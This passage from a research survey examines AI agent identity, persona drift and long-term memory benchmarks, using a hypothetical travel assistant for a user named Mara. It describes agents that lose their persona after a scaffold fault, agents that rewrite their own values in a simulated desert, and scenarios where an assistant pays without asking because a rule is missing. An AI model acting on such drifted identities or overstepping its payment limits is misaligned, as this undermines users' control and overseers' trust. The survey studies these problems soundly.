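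Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas, which are stable profiles of values and traits that a model can adopt. On the instance-persona view, a complete change of persona during a conversation replaces one individual with another. The case of Phineas Gage counts against this view. His character changed radically after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he kept his memories, and most people regard him as the same man throughout. Similarly, a model can still draw on everything earlier in the conversation after its persona changes.

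On the model-persona view, the mechanisms that produce a persona are a single mind wherever they are active. Beckmann and Butlin illustrate this with Chanda, an engineer in the television series *Pantheon*. His captors upload his mind, erase his memory every day and run several copies at once, but all the copies have his skills, temperament and values, so it seems natural to call each of them Chanda. On this view, wiping Mara's store wouldn't end the individual. But her assistant and a stranger's could also be the same mind if they used the same model and persona, even though neither remembers the other's conversations. The view also requires personas to have clear boundaries inside the model, and the evidence that they do is still limited.

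These disagreements may have no single resolution. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Shanahan (2025) suggests that a language model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts. For Mara's purposes, the assistant's remembered history and conduct matter most, whichever account of the individual is right. A court might care more about who operated the assistant when it made a booking.

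### Are all the parts present at once?

An operator can ask a narrower question without deciding what the individual is. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, treat an agent's identity as a list of ingredients, such as its name, role and constraints, and ask whether all of them are present when it acts. They write the identity as a conjunction:

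$$g = g_1 \wedge g_2 \wedge \dots \wedge g_k$$

Each $g_i$ is a condition that software can check. For example, "The agent's name is Alice" could become the condition that the word "Alice" appears in the system prompt. The scaffold logs which conditions hold at each step, where a step is a model call, a tool call, a retrieval or a memory update. The evaluator then divides the log into windows of several steps.

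An identity *occurs* in a window if each ingredient is present at some step, even if the steps differ. It is *co-instantiated* if there is at least one step at which all the ingredients are present together. With $\Diamond$ meaning "at some step in the window", the theorem that separates the two is:

$$\Diamond(p \wedge q) \Rightarrow \Diamond p \wedge \Diamond q, \quad \text{but not the reverse}$$

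If $p$ and $q$ hold together at some step, each of them holds at some step. The reverse doesn't follow. If $p$ holds only at the first of two steps and $q$ only at the second, each occurs in the window, but they never hold together. This is a standard result in modal logic, and Perrier and Bennett's contribution is to apply it to agents. An agent might correctly state its role in one answer and its payment rule in another without ever having both in its context at the same time.

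They define two scores over a set of windows:

$$P_{\text{weak}} = \frac{\text{windows in which every ingredient occurs}}{\text{all windows}}$$

$$P_{\text{strong}} = \frac{\text{windows in which all ingredients are co-instantiated}}{\text{all windows}}$$

The strong score can never exceed the weak one. Suppose a developer stops putting the self-description of Mara's assistant in every context, and the scaffold instead retrieves its parts when they seem relevant. The two parts are the role ("You are Mara's travel assistant") and the payment rule ("ask her before paying for anything"). The invented trace below covers eight model calls, grouped into four windows of two.

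| Window | First call | Second call | Both occur? | Both together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request: role | Checks prices: payment rule | Yes | No |
| 2 | Compares trains: role and payment rule | Pays for a ticket: role | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Looks up hotels: role | Reads reviews: role | No | No |
| 4 | Totals the costs: payment rule | Writes to Mara: role | Yes | No |

The weak score is $3/4 = 0.75$ and the strong score is $1/4 = 0.25$. The gap would reach its maximum of 1 if the role appeared only in odd-numbered calls and the payment rule only in even-numbered ones, because the weak score would then be 1 and the strong score 0.

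Retrieval can widen the gap, because a scaffold that selects records by similarity may not retrieve a safety constraint when the question is about investments. Perrier and Bennett also show that adding retrieval can lower an agent's strong score, because long retrieved passages may push part of the self-description out of the context window. If the context can never hold all $k$ ingredients at once, the strong score is 0. Placing a short self-description in every context, as Mara's assistant originally did, avoids these problems.

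The strong score counts window 2 as a success because both parts were present while the assistant compared trains, even though the payment rule was missing when it paid. Perrier and Bennett want to know whether the parts are together when the agent chooses an action, but their definition accepts any step in the window. A stricter evaluator could use one-step windows, where the two scores are always equal. In this trace, both scores would be $1/8$, and for the payment alone they would be 0.

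Perrier and Bennett's formal definition counts a memory condition as met if the record exists in the store, but in their example, a stored record is inactive until the scaffold retrieves it. Under the formal definition, both parts of the assistant's self-description could count as present throughout, which would raise both scores to 1. The example fits their argument better, since a record outside the context window can't affect the call.

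Perrier and Bennett acknowledge that a model can ignore an ingredient that is in its context window, as agents often did with correct records in the hard tasks of *When Does Memory Help?*. An assistant with a strong score of 1 could therefore still pay without asking. A model trained to confirm purchases might also ask Mara even when the rule is missing. The scores measure whether the scaffold delivered the text, and Perrier and Bennett have not yet computed them for real agents. To test whether the payment rule affects the assistant's behavior, a developer could run the payment call many times both with and without the rule and compare how often the assistant asks first.

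## Experiments on memory and agent identity

In February 2026, a software fault removed the self-description of an always-on personal assistant called Paul but left its conversation history in place. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reconstructed the fault and reproduced it under controlled conditions.

### The agent that stopped speaking as Paul

Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw. At set times, the scaffold sent it automated "heartbeat" messages prompting it to check whether anything needed doing. After several heartbeats, the user greeted Paul on Discord, a chat service. The agent replied as if Paul were someone else and claimed that it couldn't message the user on Discord. When the user pointed out that they were reading its messages there, it went back to talking as Paul.

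Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. To test this, he rebuilt the conversation with the self-description in the system prompt, the instructions that a scaffold places before the conversation. None of the 46 tests produced a failure, even when he replayed the original conversation word for word.

The scaffold's source code suggested a different cause. The scaffold added Paul's self-description to the system prompt when it started a session, but not when it resumed one. In a two-turn check, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478 while all 21 messages of the history remained, so the agent could still read what it had said as Paul but no longer had the self-description.

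The main experiment compared sessions where the scaffold supplied the self-description on every turn with sessions where it did so only on the first. Each session contained 1 to 15 heartbeats, followed by the original greeting. A reply counted as a failure if it contained the fixed acknowledgement meant for heartbeats, didn't recognise the Discord conversation, or treated Paul as someone else.

| Self-description supplied | Heartbeats | Any failure | Treated Paul as someone else |
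|---|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| On the first turn only | 1 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 7 | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| On the first turn only | 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Overall, 37 of the 40 sessions without a reloaded self-description failed, compared with none of the 20 controls. The number of heartbeats affected how agents failed, but not how often. After one heartbeat, half of the agents sent only the acknowledgement. After 15, none did, and more agents explained that the message was for Paul.

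A user would not have seen 9 of the 37 failed replies, because the delivery software of the time discarded replies that contained only the acknowledgement. In another 19, it would have cut the acknowledgement from the end and delivered the rest, hiding the best clue to the fault.

Agents sometimes kept the persona after losing the self-description. In 20 further sessions, Fraile Navarro replaced the heartbeats with a human conversation full of references to Paul's persona. When these sessions resumed without the self-description, no agent treated Paul as someone else. The human conversation differed from a heartbeat in content as well as in who wrote it, so the result doesn't show that human contact itself preserved the persona. An automated message about Paul's life might have worked just as well.

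Restoring the self-description at the greeting prevented the failure in all 10 sessions tested, and in another 10 where the restored prompt no longer named Discord as the channel. In five other sessions, the agent treated Paul as someone else while the self-description was missing, then spoke as Paul on the next turn, when the self-description was back.

### Represented and enacted identity

One correction from the user seemed to bring Paul back in the original incident, but the same correction restored normal conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions in the experiment. One agent answered that this was "still a conversation between [the user] and Paul — not for me".

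Fraile Navarro then asked agents that had apparently recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only 1 of 18 still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 controls, which had received the self-description on every turn. The controls typically said they were Paul, running on Opus 4.5. Most of the recovered agents said they were Claude, and a few added that "Paul" was the name of the bot.

He distinguishes between represented and enacted identity to describe this result. The context represents an identity if it contains information about that identity. The agent enacts an identity if it speaks as that identity and uses "I" to refer to it. For example, a context containing a biography of Napoleon represents Napoleon, but the model doesn't normally answer as him. After the fault, the history still represented Paul, but the agent enacted Claude.

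The difference does not always show in ordinary conversation. When Fraile Navarro left the name "Paul" out of the greeting, none of 10 agents without the self-description referred to Paul as someone else. But when he asked them directly, all 10 said they were Claude.

The figures of 1 in 18 and 17 in 17 come from a scoring method that he revised after seeing the replies. Under the original method, the chosen judge counted 0 of 18 recovered agents and 15 of 17 controls as Paul. Other judges counted as few as 6 of the 17 controls, because they disagreed about replies that mentioned both Paul and Claude. Under the revised method, judges decide which of the two the agent presents as "I", and all three gave identical scores. Changing the method afterwards is a weakness, but every judge's scores also differed between recovered agents and controls under the original method.

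The most serious alternative explanation is that the model was following its current instructions. Without Paul's self-description, the system prompt still contained more than 27,000 characters of the scaffold's own instructions. Developers train models to give system prompts priority, so a model could reasonably take its role from those instructions and treat older messages about Paul as background. In that case, the experiment shows that the position of an instruction matters, but nothing specific to identity. Removing a different standing instruction, such as one to answer in French, would help test this. If the agent also stopped using French after a heartbeat but kept using it after a long French conversation, the same mechanism could explain both results.

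Fraile Navarro suggests that the agent fell back on the identity it had acquired in training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default assistant persona to a direction in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Both explanations may be partly right. Testing the agent with a system prompt that describes no role would help to distinguish them.

For Mara, the practical risk is the same under either explanation. If her assistant's scaffold had this fault, the assistant might discuss a trip to Gothenburg as usual while its context lacked the rule to ask her before paying. The study measured how agents identified themselves and recognised a conversation, but did not test whether they broke rules like this one. It also covered only one model, one persona and one scaffold, and sent the heartbeats in quick succession instead of over days. The fault does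 occur elsewhere. Three months after the incident, another OpenClaw user reported that resumed sessions behaved like generic Claude, and the developers changed the default so that the self-description is reloaded on every turn.

### Restoring a self-description after memories have formed

Paul returned as soon as the self-description did. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that an agent may not recover so easily if it has stored memories while using a different self-description. The argument starts from five layers of an agent that can change:

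| Layer | Contents | How easily people can observe it | Illustrative governance load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General abilities and knowledge from initial training | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | Tendencies from later training, such as refusing harmful requests | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | The self-description | Easily, by reading it | 0.02 |
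| Memory | Stored records | The contents are readable, but their effects are less clear | 0.61 |
| Weight-level adaptation | Changes to the weights during use | Hardly at all | 0.90 |

The governance load $g$ is meant to indicate how hard a layer is to oversee:

$$g = \frac{\mu c(1-r)}{o + 0.05}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ is how strongly it affects behaviour, $r$ is how easily people can reverse a change, and $o$ is how easily they can observe one. For memory, Tallam uses $0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.65 / 0.60 \approx 0.61$. These values are illustrative, not measured, and the ranking depends on them. If a store keeps every old version, raising $r$ from 0.35 to 0.95, the load for memory falls to about 0.05.

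The layers also affect each other. A self-description influences which experiences an agent saves, so restoring the original description may leave memories shaped by the edited version. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem and measures it as hysteresis, the dependence of a system's present state on its past, as when a piece of iron can stay magnetised after the magnet is gone.

Tallam tested this on an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description had instructions to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty, while the edited one had instructions to be concise and decisive, with few caveats. In the memory phase, a scripted user repeatedly asked for fast, confident answers, and the agent decided whether to store these exchanges. It then received five tasks, such as advising on a suspicious payment or an urgent software fix that had barely been tested. GPT-4.1 scored the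 answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Edited trait | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-description, no memories | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description, no memories | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited self-description with memories | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original restored, memories kept | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

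"Edited trait" is how strongly an answer shows the concise, decisive style. Tallam calculates the hysteresis ratio from this column:

$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

The ratio is the share of the full shift that remains after the original self-description returns, so 0 would mean complete recovery and 1 would mean no recovery. About two-thirds of the shift remained.

The figure of 0.68 is imprecise. The same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. With only five tasks, one extra point on one restored answer would change the main ratio by 0.04. The agent also scored 7, the maximum, for the edited trait before it had any memories, so the scale couldn't show any further increase.

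A larger problem is that the agent may have been obeying the user. In the stored exchanges, the user asked for speed, and in one asked the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness in the first response". The user never withdrew these requests, so even an agent with a careful self-description would have good reason to answer briefly. Suppose Mara asks for shorter messages during a week when her assistant has an experimental self-description. If the assistant still writes short messages after the operator restores the old self-description, it is respecting her request.

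No condition tested an agent that kept the original self-description throughout and gathered its memories from the same user making the same requests. The base model keeps nothing between calls, so the edited self-description can have a lasting effect only through the records the agent saved while using it. If the agent in the missing condition also scored about 5.4, the user's requests alone would explain the result. A score near 2 would suggest that the edited self-description had changed what the agent saved.

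In a later pilot with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam replaced the user's requests with 50 fixed technical questions and answers. Tallam measured the distance between each answer's embedding and that of the original agent's answer, rather than using a judge. The average ratios were 0.78 and 0.80, so answers still differed substantially after the original self-description was restored.

This removes the user's preferences as an explanation but creates a more basic problem, because the 50 items were the same whichever self-description the agent had. The restored agent received the original self-description plus 50 technical items, just as it would have if nobody had edited the self-description. The pilot therefore can't show a lasting effect of the edit, only that extra text in the context changes an agent's answers.

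Tallam acknowledges that the pilot can't separate an effect of memory from general sensitivity to context, and plans a larger study. One new condition will restore the self-description and clear the memory. As Tallam notes, this gives the model the same input as the original condition, so the outcome is almost certain in advance. Another condition will use irrelevant text of equal length, which should be more informative. Measuring hysteresis, though, requires the agent to write its own memories under each self-description.

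A researcher's choice of wording can make a memory look much safer than one the agent would have formed itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) compared agents that had done an earlier task themselves with agents that received a history written by researchers. When the experience was out of date, agents that had done the task themselves succeeded in 46% of cases. Agents with a written history succeeded in 58% of cases, and in 88% when the history included a step for checking the result, because they copied the check.

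### Agents that rewrite their own values

In Tallam's experiment, the researcher edited the self-description, whereas Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, studied agents that could edit their own. They placed 25 agents in a simulated desert without enough water for everyone. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, but each had its own values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. The characters ranged from a cooperative medic to a poisoner.

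Each agent has an original profile that never changes and a current profile that it can revise, and it sees both on every turn. It writes its own memories and rates their importance from 1 to 10. When the ratings of new memories add up to a set threshold, the agent reflects on the most important ones and decides whether to revise its current profile.

The researchers first ran the simulation nine times, with three levels of water loss and up to 300 turns per run. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. For example, a disgraced negotiator called Seraveth added, "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." In one run, a water trader called Hale revised its profile five times without completing a trade and eventually described itself as "capable of self-deception". In six of its nine runs, Hale died before it could reflect, so the results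 overrepresent agents that survived long enough to change.

The researchers chose the self-deception category after reading the additions, and nobody has independently repeated the classification. Counting additions can also misrepresent moral change. In one run, the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries, but a net gain of only one boundary that protected other agents.

A second experiment varied the reflection threshold, with one run of 40 turns at each level:

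| Threshold | Agents that revised their profile | Average turn of first revision | Net boundaries protecting others, ruthless agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 25 | 18.6 | +2 |
| 80 | 2 of 25 | 27.0 | +2 |
| 150 | 1 of 25 | 35.0 | 0 |

A lower threshold led to earlier and more frequent revisions, as one would expect when agents have more opportunities to reflect. The runs provide little evidence about whether the threshold affects the direction of change, because only 8 of the 75 profiles changed.

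A revised profile doesn't show that an agent's values have changed. In behavioural terms, a value is a stable tendency to favour some outcomes over others. A new boundary is a sentence written by a model whose weights haven't changed. The simulation doesn't enforce boundaries, so the agent may break a new one on the next turn. The sentence enters every later context and could influence later choices, but only a test of those choices can show whether it does. The simulation logs every action, so researchers could check whether agents became less likely to betray others after promising not to. Ng and colleagues also distinguish between revised profiles and changed values, and don't claim that the agents acquired new values.

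The agents' moral language may come from Claude's training and the wording of the prompts rather than from their experiences in the desert. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and harmless, which could lead even a ruthless character to write prosocial promises. The prompts don't mention self-deception, but the opening instructions tell each agent that it may come to see things differently and revise who it is. Seeing two profiles side by side could also suggest that change is expected. The reflection prompt does the opposite by describing no change as the expected outcome.

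The experiment lacked a control group of agents with no assigned persona in the same desert. If those agents wrote similar boundaries, the assigned personas wouldn't be needed to explain them. Ng and colleagues also want to test a setting with plenty of water, to see whether scarcity matters, and a reflection prompt that hides the original profile, to see whether comparing two versions of themselves encourages agents to make revisions.

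### Persona drift in long sessions

An agent can also depart from its assigned role even when nobody edits or removes its self-description. This is persona drift, and it differs from memory drift because the stored text may not change. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause is attention decay. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) explains that the system prompt may have less influence as the conversation grows.

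*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models became worse at staying in character over long dialogues, especially when the dialogue had a practical goal. This is a concern for a travel assistant, whose conversations mostly have practical goals. But a study of real coding sessions found a different pattern over time.

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026; not the team behind *Always-On Agents*) collected 57 long coding sessions from volunteers for *ContextEcho*. At several points, they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and discarded the copy so the question couldn't affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length.

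The main questions included "What's your favorite programming language and why?" An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it resembled a standard assistant's cautious style. An answer that denied having preferences scored high, and one that chose Python scored low. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

With one session as the context, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Across all 57 sessions, drift was already present at the first measurement, about a tenth of the way through, and declined slightly afterwards. This doesn't fit the idea that the persona steadily fades as the conversation grows. Summarising older messages to free up context didn't reset the drift. Across 169 summaries, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03.

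The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5 answering the questions in all 57 sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165. But five judges disagreed on whether the gap was positive or negative, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The evidence for a change in style is stronger because some tests needed no judge. For example, after the coding session, several models wrote much longer answers when asked for a single command.

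The drift probably has little to do with an agent's own history. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had a similar effect, so the models may have been copying the tone of the text they read. In the 23-model comparison, every model also read a session that Claude had produced, so most of them were continuing another model's work. A short reminder restored the usual style, but other reminders worked about as well in control tests, so the reminder didn't specifically repair a persona.

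The coding models' answers to questions such as "Who are you?" hardly drifted, whereas Paul's changed completely. These results are compatible because the coding models mostly had no special persona to lose, so their usual answers remained correct, while Paul's name and role depended on text that the scaffold had stopped supplying.

Results for newer models vary widely, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

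Most of these measures concern style or what an agent says about itself. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) tests more directly whether financial agents keep to their assigned instructions in a simulated market. The simulation sets each asset's true value but hides it from the agents, so researchers can judge the agents' decisions against an objective standard.

### What the experiments jointly support

The experiments suggest that an agent's apparent identity depends on the text it receives at the time. The self-description is an important part of that text, but recent conversation can temporarily replace it, as happened with some of the Paul agents. The simplest reading of Tallam's first experiment is that stored requests can also outweigh it. Even if the scaffold loads the self-description correctly, the agent may not behave as described, because other records enter the context too.

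An agent's description of itself can also differ from its behavior. Some Paul agents talked normally but identified themselves as Claude. The agents in the desert wrote new moral boundaries, but nobody has shown that their behavior changed to match.

The evidence is much weaker for the stronger claim that editing an agent's self-description has a lasting effect through memory. The claim is plausible because an agent told to be quick may save different lessons from one told to be careful. To test it, researchers could give two copies of Mara's assistant the same month of requests, one with its original self-description and one with an instruction to book quickly. They would then give both copies the original self-description, let each keep the memories it had written, and count how often each paid without asking Mara.

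## How long-term memory is evaluated

Counting how often an assistant pays without asking measures what it does, but most published tests of long-term memory score a system's answers to questions about a long history of conversations it has been given. Correct answers don't guarantee that the agent's store is undamaged, and even an agent with an accurate store can do the wrong thing.

### Answers, retrieved records, stores and actions

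An evaluator can examine the answer the agent gives, the records the scaffold retrieves, the state of the memory store, or the action the agent takes. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) divides existing tests into two broader groups, those that check the memory at intermediate steps and those that check only the final outcome.

Suppose repeated rewriting has turned Mara's remark about flying into "Mara never flies" in the assistant's memory, and she asks for a weekend in Gothenburg. The assistant proposes a train and books it once she agrees. The mistake would matter only if she asked for something like a trip to Japan, where taking a train isn't practical.

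Now suppose the store is accurate and the scaffold retrieves "Mara lives in Oslo". The assistant tells Mara it will book the train from Oslo. But the railway's booking form still has Lyon filled in as the departure station, and the assistant submits it without checking.

| What the evaluator examines | Store contains "Mara never flies" | Accurate store, form set to Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Right | Right |
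| Retrieved records | The relevant record, but with false content | Right |
| Store | Wrong | Right |
| Action | Right | Wrong |

In both cases, the assistant would pass a test that only checked whether retrieval found the relevant record. Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes existing benchmarks, arguing that customer-support agents fail because they skip policy checks or misuse tools, rather than because they forget a fact.

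Some newer tests score memory and task performance separately. *PraxisMemBench*, the benchmark in *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), has a test set of 20 users and 500 sessions in areas such as travel, shopping and health. Some sessions measure only retrieval, including what share of the retrieved material is relevant and what share of the relevant material the system found. In others, the agent has to use tools or produce a document, and receives separate scores for personal memory, procedural memory and carrying out the task.

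### Question-answering tests

Many of the scores for memory systems such as Mem0 and REALM come from LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark. According to Du, its conversations have up to 35 sessions, more than 300 turns and 9,000 to 16,000 tokens. Current models can read that much text in one call. LoCoMo can therefore test whether a memory system finds details as well as a model that reads the whole conversation, but not whether the system can handle a history too long for one call.

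LoCoMo scores are also hard to compare because papers calculate them differently. RaMem's score measures word overlap with a reference answer, while REALM's is the share of answers that a model judged correct. Word overlap gives a lower score to a correct answer worded differently from the reference, and a judging model may mark a vague answer correct, so the two scores don't show which system remembers better.

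Even a fair ranking of memory systems may depend on when the evaluator asks questions. *ShiftBench* (Zhang, 2026) compared overall accuracy on LoCoMo with how well a system recovers after the conversation shifts. Among simple word-matching methods, an interruption partly reversed the ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.30 (1 means the same order and −1 the opposite).

LongMemEval uses longer histories of about 115,000 tokens. *When Does Memory Help?* lists the five abilities LongMemEval covers: extracting information, combining information across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated facts, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

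*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reports that, on LongMemEval with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the paper's own system, StateMem, scored 65.6% and Mem0 scored 59.4%. The same model scored 66.6% with the full history in its context, so even the best memory system did no better than reading the history. Any advantage it has would be lower cost or the ability to handle longer histories. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 58.0% and Mem0 scored 56.6%, a gap that could be chance because each score comes from a single run. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, so these aren't the best scores that current models could reach.

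MemoryAgentBench takes existing long-text datasets and feeds them to the agent in pieces. Du lists four abilities it tests: accurate retrieval, learning during the test, long-range understanding, and selective forgetting. *Harness the Memory* (2026) points out that for three of the four, the pieces come from one continuous input rather than separate sessions. Such a test shows whether an agent can absorb material gradually, but it doesn't simulate situations such as a user returning after two months with a new address.

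*Harness the Memory* also rates benchmarks on whether they require updating, consolidation, forgetting and other operations. It notes that answering questions about updated facts requires only the current value. A system that deleted Mara's Lyon address would answer such a question correctly, even though it would no longer have a record of where she lived in April.

### Tests in which memory has to guide action

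In MemoryArena, an agent navigates websites, makes plans that fit a user's preferences, searches for information in stages, and solves formal reasoning problems. Later parts of each task depend on what the agent learned in earlier parts. Du reports that models with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo dropped to 40–60% in MemoryArena, and attributes the drop to a gap between recalling facts and using them.

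That explanation is plausible, but the comparison alone doesn't establish it. Navigating a website is harder than answering a question, so an agent could fail even with perfect memory. A useful control would place the necessary information directly in the agent's context. If the agent still failed, memory would not be the main problem. *When Does Memory Help?* gives more direct evidence, because its benchmark checks the final state of a simulated world as well as what the agent retrieved. On its hard tasks, agents often retrieved a correct value but failed to act on it.

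*Momento* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 161 service tasks, such as making reservations and placing orders. Each task spans several sessions, and a model plays a user whose preferences change and who refers to earlier conversations. The agent can search previous sessions by date and content. To succeed, it has to leave the database in the right state, give a satisfactory reply, and make the right tool calls in the right order.

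The researchers ran each task three times. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Right database state | Satisfactory reply | Right tool calls | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 78.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.7 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 82.4 | 95.8 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 77.9 | 94.6 | 80.5 | 73.9 | 39.1 |
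| Qwen3.6 35B | 72.9 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 32.9 |

The replies were right more often than the resulting databases were. With Gemma 4 31B, at least 10% of runs must have produced a satisfactory reply but a wrong database. The same model completed 126 tasks in at least one run but only 77 in every run, so a single run would be weak evidence of whether Mara could rely on it.

Most failures involved missing tool calls, usually ones that check or look up information, such as a customer's membership benefits. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents assume the session history is still accurate and don't verify it. But their main results don't include the same tasks without earlier sessions, so memory may not be the cause. An agent might skip the membership check for a new customer too. Under the strict rule about tool calls, an agent can also fail despite reaching the right result another way.

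All five models are relatively small, and they all used the same memory system. The results therefore compare models, not ways of storing memories.

### Many questions about one fact

A system that correctly answers "Where does Mara live?" may not be able to say where she lived before. Ordinary benchmarks count these as two unrelated questions. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead groups questions by the fact they concern.

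MemTrace contains 835 items, mostly facts such as a job or a preference, about 20 simulated users. The researchers ask about the same fact at up to eight points as the conversation history grows. For Mara's home, they would ask where she lives now, where she lived earlier, and how her home has changed. Two other kinds of question test what a system does without supporting evidence. One is about something the user never mentioned, such as the name of Mara's sister, and the system should say that the information is missing. The other contains a false premise, such as "Now that Mara has moved to Bergen", which the system should correct.

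The study covered 13 systems. Three were models that read the whole history, and the other ten passed retrieved or stored evidence to GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the answer. The table shows accuracy for five of the systems. The first three columns give averages for the last two of the eight points.

| System | Current state | Earlier state | How it changed | Corrected a false premise | Handled an unmentioned fact |
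|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2, graph search | 45.4% | 50.9% | 13.4% | 80.2% | 94.4% |
| Mem-T, trained memory manager | 40.4% | 47.3% | 19.8% | 73.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, full history | 32.7% | 44.2% | 6.7% | 88.6% | 89.6% |
| A-MEM | 42.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 20.1% | 97.4% |
| Mem0 | 31.5% | 29.7% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 99.3% |

Every system was bad at describing change, even if it could often give the separate states. Mem0 appeared very safe on questions about unmentioned facts, but it also declined to answer 82.5% of the questions with a false premise. It seems to have declined questions of all kinds rather than been good at detecting when information was missing.

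Accuracy fell as the histories grew. Qwen3.5-35B correctly answered 49.0% of questions about change at the first two points and 6.7% at the last two. The drop doesn't measure forgetting alone, because the researchers could ask about a fact only after the user had mentioned it. The later questions therefore included newer facts, some only a few sessions old.

Long and colleagues claim that systems fail mainly because they don't use evidence, not because they can't retrieve it. For 300 questions, they checked whether a simple embedding search could find the session containing the answer. The search missed the session for 21 questions, but found it for 220 that the original system had answered incorrectly. The remaining 59 had correct answers.

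However, the search that found the session was separate from the one each memory system used. If Mem0 had never saved the relevant fact, that search could still find it in the original conversations, and the failure would count as unused evidence. When the researchers gave the answering model the exact evidence for such questions, it answered 80% to 84% of them correctly, so the problem lay largely in choosing the right passage and presenting it clearly. Many people would call that a retrieval problem. Long and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right session is a weak test and that the ratio depends on the search method.

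Locating a failure more precisely requires a log of what the memory system did. *MemTrace* (2026), a different work with the same name, follows information through a system's operations to find the one that went wrong. It includes 160 failures in which researchers labelled the faulty operations by hand, as a standard for checking automatic diagnoses.

### Reconstructing a user from the store

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examine the memory store itself in *MemAudit*, originally titled *MEMPROBE*. They created 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics, including skills, knowledge, past events and preferences for how an assistant should behave. For each characteristic, they wrote a task that might reveal it without naming it. In one task, a user asks for help deciding whether to repay a loan early and shows a cautious attitude to money in follow-up messages.

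After all 31 tasks, a model reads the store and tries to describe each hidden characteristic. A second model grades each description from 0 to 1. The test runs twice, once with the whole store and once with only the five records that the memory system retrieves for each characteristic.

| Memory | Tasks completed | Recovery from the whole store | Recovery from five records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.935% | 0.000 | — |
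| Every message, unedited | 99.935% | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-MEM | 99.935% | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 99.871% | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 99.935% | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Mem-T's score for the whole store is not comparable with the others, because its store was too large for the reading model's context window.

In Ma and colleagues' evaluation, an agent without memory failed only one of 1,550 tasks. The tasks were ordinary requests that didn't require memory. Ma and colleagues conclude that completing tasks well doesn't show that an agent has a good memory. That is true of these tasks, but the result doesn't rule out measuring memory through tasks that depend on it, as Momento does.

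The score of about 0.6 is also weaker evidence of lost information than it seems. The store of unedited messages contained everything the user had said, yet the reading model scored only 0.624 with it. Ma and colleagues' automatic diagnosis still classed 481 of that store's 1,550 results as memory failures. The reading model must have failed to draw the right inference, or the diagnosis was wrong about what the user had revealed. Measured against that practical maximum, A-MEM and Mem0 lost almost nothing when they wrote their records.

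Restricting the reader to five records had a larger effect. Under this limit, A-MEM's notes did better than the unedited messages, which suggests that rewriting can make information easier to find. Past events were hardest to recover, with scores of 0.23 to 0.35 from five records, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for preferences about assistance. A description of an event had to include its consequences, and users usually mentioned an event only once.

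The score of exactly zero without memory probably means that an empty store automatically gets no credit. A better baseline would give the reading model another user's store. If the model still scored 0.3 by guessing common preferences, a score of 0.6 with the right user's store would be much less impressive.

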